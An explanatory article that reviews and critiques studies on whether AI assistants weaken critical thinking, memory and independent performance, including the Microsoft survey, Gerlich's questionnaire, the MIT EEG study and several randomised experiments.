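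A reporter who wrote that AI reduces critical thinking could point to the paper's own language, though that language does not excuse a headline about brain damage. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation, but two sentences later they write that task confidence "significantly influences how users engage with AI tools", and their subtitle includes the phrase "Confidence Effects". Their claim that AI tools encourage over-reliance also goes further than their data, because they define over-reliance as accepting incorrect recommendations and did not check whether the AI's answers were correct. By that definition, a worker who accepts a correct answer without thinking has not over-relied on the tool.

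### AI that challenges its users

The researchers' preferred remedy is to redesign the tools. Most AI assistants are meant to finish a job quickly. Sarkar wants AI to "challenge, not obey", and he and his colleagues have built prototypes that produce "provocations", short critiques that point out a fallacy, raise an alternative or offer a counterargument while someone works. In the example from his talk, a woman at a drinks company is writing a proposal about sustainable packaging. She reads the important parts of an industry report herself and builds her own outline, while the tool comments on both. She can reject a comment, and Sarkar counts that as a success if she understands her work well enough to know why.

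Some evidence supports this idea. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that making users wait before they see the AI's answer, or having them interact with it, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. In another Microsoft study, 21 people tried two AI tools on an investment task. One recommended choices. The other asked users to explain their reasoning first and then gave feedback on it. This encouraged them to reflect more deeply, although some found the feedback too general. Microsoft Research also notes that such feedback could reinforce people's existing biases.

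Sarkar's claims for the approach are stronger than some of his evidence. He told his audience that tools like this can "reverse the loss of creativity". In his notes, he supports this with a study of provocations in spreadsheet work that he wrote with Ian Drosos and others, but he acknowledges that its increase in the variety of results was not statistically significant. He also cites more promising results from other researchers' experiments. People may not want a tool that argues with them, however. Microsoft warns that users will be frustrated if there is too much friction and will ignore it if there is too little.

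### Microsoft's interest

Six of the seven authors worked for a company that sells AI tools, and critics have drawn different conclusions from this. Olson noted that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI that year, and doubted that "genuine scientific enquiry" was the main reason for publishing. Undark reported that some experts think such research may mean large technology companies are taking the possible harms of their products seriously. People also tend to believe a result more readily when it seems to go against the interests of whoever publishes it.

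Undark accuses the paper of a "particular spin", saying the authors present AI's ability to reduce mental load as helpful because automating many tasks frees people for other work. The charge is weak because the words Undark quotes are part of a possible explanation for why confidence in AI and self-confidence had opposite links with effort. The same sentence also describes workers who are sure of themselves engaging more with the AI's answers, and it doesn't mention freeing anyone for other work.

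Some of the researchers also have a more specific interest in the proposed remedy, better-designed AI. Microsoft Research lists five of the seven as current or former members of Tools for Thought, the team that builds the prototypes. A survey showing that ordinary AI assistants discourage critical thinking gives that team a problem to solve. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the researchers warned about causation and self-report, which people determined to exaggerate would be unlikely to do. But it may help explain why their public statements propose better-designed AI much more often than using less of it.

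The paper recommends training workers to verify AI output and to maintain their basic skills in finding information and solving problems, but its conclusion is about how to design AI tools. Vecchione pointed out that employers press knowledge workers to produce, which can lead them to skip critical thinking to meet a deadline. Lowering the sales representative's daily quota might do more for critical thinking than a tool that asks questions the representative has no time to answer.

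## What later studies of cognitive offloading show

Writers who argue that AI weakens thinking often cite the Microsoft survey together with two other studies from 2025, Gerlich's questionnaire study *AI Tools in Society* and an MIT experiment that recorded brain activity. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, groups all three under "Reasoning & critical thinking". A New Scientist feature similarly mentioned professionals who "disengage their critical thinking skills" and learners with reduced brain connectivity in the same sentence.

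The three studies measured different things, so their agreement does not strengthen the evidence as it would if they had measured the same thing. Workers in the Microsoft survey described their effort on particular tasks, Gerlich's participants rated their general habits, and the MIT team measured electrical activity in people's brains while they wrote. Some newer experiments come closer to testing the headline claim that AI makes us dumber, because the researchers tested people after taking the AI away.

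A similar dispute began before chatbots. In 2011 the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner described what became known as the "Google effect", in which people remember where to find information better than the information itself. Gerlich cites their work to support a worry that memory may decline. But a change in what people remember doesn't show that their memory has got worse. The evidence is also mixed. In 2018 a replication project led by the economist Colin Camerer repeated one of the 2011 experiments with more people and did not reproduce its result, although that experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers, not whether they forget things.

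### Gerlich's survey of habits

Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School recruited 666 people in the United Kingdom through social media. They answered a 23-item questionnaire, and he interviewed 50 of them. Those who said they used AI tools more often rated their own critical thinking lower. Gerlich attributes over half of this link to cognitive offloading, though he measured offloading with questions about search engines, smartphones and other digital devices in general.

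Gerlich asked participants how often they use AI, which the Microsoft survey did not measure. "The more people use AI, the less they think critically" would therefore have been a fairer headline for Gerlich's study than for the Microsoft survey, which received it.

The main problem is how Gerlich measured critical thinking. His paper describes the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, an established 50-question test, but the questionnaire in his appendix contains no test questions. Its eight items on critical thinking ask, for example, how often people compare several sources and how confident they are that they can spot fake news. An overconfident person who reasons badly could score well. The Decoder's *Frequent AI use linked to lower critical thinking scores, research shows* nevertheless reported that heavy users perform worse on critical thinking tests. This mistake is easy to make because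 the paper's discussion section refers to scores from assessments like Halpern's.

The participants also did not resemble the general public. Almost half had doctorates, and 22% were in top management. Younger people used AI more and rated their critical thinking lower, so age could explain part of the link between the two. People who already disliked checking sources may also have turned to AI more readily.

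Gerlich's statistics also have problems. The correlation between AI use and critical thinking, on a scale from −1 to 1, is −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another, and he does not explain the difference. He presents another table as a comparison of critical thinking at different levels of AI use, but it has no row for AI use. A second table duplicated that one by mistake. Gerlich replaced the duplicate in a *Correction* (2025) and stated that his conclusions were unaffected, but the two tables still have the same figures for education, even though they are supposed to describe different outcomes.

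In February 2026 a Substack writer, N. Pookins, criticised the sample, the self-ratings and the overlap between questions in Gerlich's study. The University of Maine at Presque Isle's summary of the post, *Highly-Cited “AI Erodes Critical Thinking” Study Appears To Be AI Generated Slop*, repeats his suspicion that AI may have written the paper. That is an allegation, but anyone can check the point about self-ratings in the appendix. Gerlich's data show that people who report using AI more also report less careful habits, not that anyone's ability has fallen.

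### Brain activity while writing

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues at MIT (2025) had 54 people, mostly students from the Boston area, write essays on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and a third had no tools. They wrote in three sessions, with 20 minutes for each essay, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG).

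ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, meaning signals from different places on the scalp were less closely linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them. The researchers called the long-term harm from this "cognitive debt".

Lower connectivity fits the idea that people put less effort into writing with ChatGPT, but it does not show damage. Most people's brains would probably be less active when accepting a paragraph than when composing one. The trouble people had quoting their essays is also unsurprising, since they had less practice with sentences they didn't write.

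The only evidence on what happened after people stopped using ChatGPT comes from a fourth session, in which 18 participants switched, either from ChatGPT to writing without help or the reverse. The former ChatGPT users did not fully catch up. But the two groups differed in both their earlier and their current use of ChatGPT, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, list further problems with the MIT study. They calculate that a study of this design needed about 159 participants. The MIT team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how it chose them or corrected for false positives, which become likely with so many tests. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group seemed to show more connections than the group without tools. The MIT paper also contradicts itself on the direction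 of the fourth session's quoting results.

Stanković and colleagues also point out that people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people with no tools. If relying on any outside help created cognitive debt, the search group should have had it too. The critics conclude that the results may reflect where people directed their attention, and that there is no strong evidence that ChatGPT made their performance worse.

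Kosmyna's team also objected to the headlines in their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, where they asked people, especially journalists, not to use words such as "stupid", "dumb", "brain rot", "harm" or "damage". The request was online by 21 June 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted it on his blog. The Microsoft authors made no comparable request.

The MIT team explained that their paper does not use those words, but they wrote in their summary that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". TIME quoted part of that line in Chow's *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills* (2025). As with the Microsoft paper, some of the alarming language came from the researchers.

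### What people learn when AI helps

Two of the Microsoft survey's authors, Sean Rintel and Lev Tankelevitch, also worked on a randomised experiment in schools. *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2025) compared using a chatbot with taking notes. According to the researchers' account in Schools Week, over 400 students at seven secondary schools in England each read two short history passages. They studied one with a chatbot. For the other, some only took notes, and the rest took notes and used the chatbot. Three days later, they took a test on what they remembered and understood.

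The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, reported that students did better after taking notes, with or without the chatbot, than after using the chatbot alone. They enjoyed using the chatbot, so a survey of their feelings about it might have given a different impression. The results are good evidence that a chatbot is a poor replacement for note-taking. But no student read a passage without notes or AI, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot made learning worse than plain reading. It also measured how much students learned from particular texts, not whether their ability to learn had changed.

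Zhi and colleagues studied the timing of AI use. Their 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. They had seven documents, including a leaked estimate of cleanup costs, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday. Some participants had 10 minutes and others had 30. The researchers randomly assigned them to have a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

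The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which documents to trust, and lost points for errors and made-up information. With only 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did better, averaging 3.80 with early access and 3.49 with continuous access, against 2.75 without AI. With 30 minutes, people who began without the chatbot tended to write better essays. According to the paper's abstract, early AI use "impaired" performance here, but in the results section this is only a "trend" towards lower scores. The evidence is stronger for the overall finding that AI's effect depends on the time available.

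An essay written with a chatbot is partly the chatbot's work, so its score doesn't show how well the person thought. The memory test is more informative because participants took it without AI. Among participants given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. Extra time greatly improved memory for people who started on their own, but not for people who started with AI. They learned less about this case, which is different from becoming worse at reasoning.

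Among people given 30 minutes, those who received the chatbot only near the end wrote more balanced essays than those without AI, and made about as many arguments.

Participants also rated their own critical thinking, and these ratings barely differed between the groups, although the essay scores did differ. This casts doubt on the Microsoft survey and Gerlich's, which both relied on people's own accounts. The surveys could have understated the harm as easily as overstated it, since people who can't detect a change in their thinking could either miss a decline or imagine one.

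Results on longer-term learning conflict. *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* reports a randomised trial in which 50 undergraduates practised essay writing with or without AI. When both groups wrote without AI 14 days later, those who had practised with it averaged 6.50 and the others 6.23. The trial was too small to show whether AI helped or harmed learning, as its results are compatible with anything from a 1.6-point advantage for the AI group to a 1.1-point disadvantage. A 2025 trial by André Barcaui found that undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework did worse later.

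### Losing the AI after ten minutes

The largest of these studies directly tested how people perform without assistance. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for the three experiments reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. The researchers came from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Oxford, MIT and UCLA.

In the first experiment, all participants worked through 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. A randomly chosen group had a chatbot, GPT-5, next to the problems. The researchers had already given the chatbot the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the chatbot without warning and gave both groups the same three problems to solve without help. Participants could skip any problem, which the researchers treated as a sign of giving up. The second experiment repeated this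 with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct without AI: AI group | Correct without AI: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group got fewer answers right in every experiment. They also skipped more, although the difference in the second experiment was small enough to be due to chance.

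Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but someone in the AI group who was bad at fractions could reach 3 by copying from the chatbot. In all, they excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, which probably left more weak participants in the AI group. The second experiment is the better guide because they tested everyone before the chatbot appeared and used those scores instead. The gap in correct answers was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment.

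How people used the chatbot seemed to affect their results. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65% of the final problems right. Those who asked for hints or explanations got 76%, almost the same as the control group. The few who said they had not used the chatbot got 89%. All these groups had similar scores at the start, but people chose how to use the AI, so the hint users may have been more motivated.

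These experiments provide much better evidence of cause than the surveys do, because the researchers assigned the AI at random. People who had used it performed worse immediately after losing it, but they are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in ten minutes. They may have missed a warm-up, since the control group had just practised on a series of problems and the researchers chose fractions partly because people improve at them with practice. They may also have been annoyed at losing the chatbot, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so they lost no money by skipping problems.

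The researchers suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not test them. No one retested the participants hours or days later, so the effect might fade by the next morning or build up with daily use.

Some other experiments suggest that AI can help without this drawback if people do some of the work first. Liu and colleagues cite a study of high school mathematics by Hamsa Bastani and others, in which students who practised with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without it, but a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. Zhi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and others, in which AI explanations helped students most on a later test if they had tried the problems themselves first.

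### Effects over weeks and years

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab followed 67 participants over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged alone whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new headlines without it.

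While people had the chatbot's help, their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. But when they judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The abstract gives this drop as "15.3%", which readers could mistake for a relative decline. The figure compares two points in the study, not people who used AI with people who didn't. Nearly all the decline came from fake items, while accuracy on real news stayed about the same.

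The test at the start of each session is more relevant to lasting loss, because people judged items alone after two weeks without the chatbot. Their accuracy on this test was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger fall after each conversation came at least partly from short-term dependence or tiredness, and that people recovered to some extent between sessions.

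The study had no group that did the same task for four weeks without AI. People might have become bored and less careful even without AI, or the later items might have been harder. Of the 105 people who started, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks. The results do show that participants did not get better at spotting fake news by themselves, although over the month 18 of them grew more confident that the AI was teaching them.

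The conversations also provide some tentative evidence about the remedy Sarkar favours, AI that challenges its users. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to do better when they later worked alone, but those whose chatbot played devil's advocate tended to do worse. These correlations come from a search through many conversation styles, and only six people had a chatbot that played devil's advocate, so they should be treated more as ideas for future experiments than as findings.

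Long-term evidence is rarer and observational. *PAUSE* describes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them, and they did worse on related questions in later supervised tests. Medical educators use "never-skilling" to describe students failing to learn a skill because they skip practice, as distinct from losing a skill they once had.

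The closest evidence of actual skill loss in trained workers comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors who perform colonoscopies became worse at detecting disease unaided after working with an AI tool. The researchers did not assign the tool at random, so another change at the clinics may explain the decline, and the tool analysed images rather than answering questions. The result fits what Cash and colleagues expect when experts hand over part of a skill they have already learned, but the researchers did not test whether the doctors had become worse at thinking in general.
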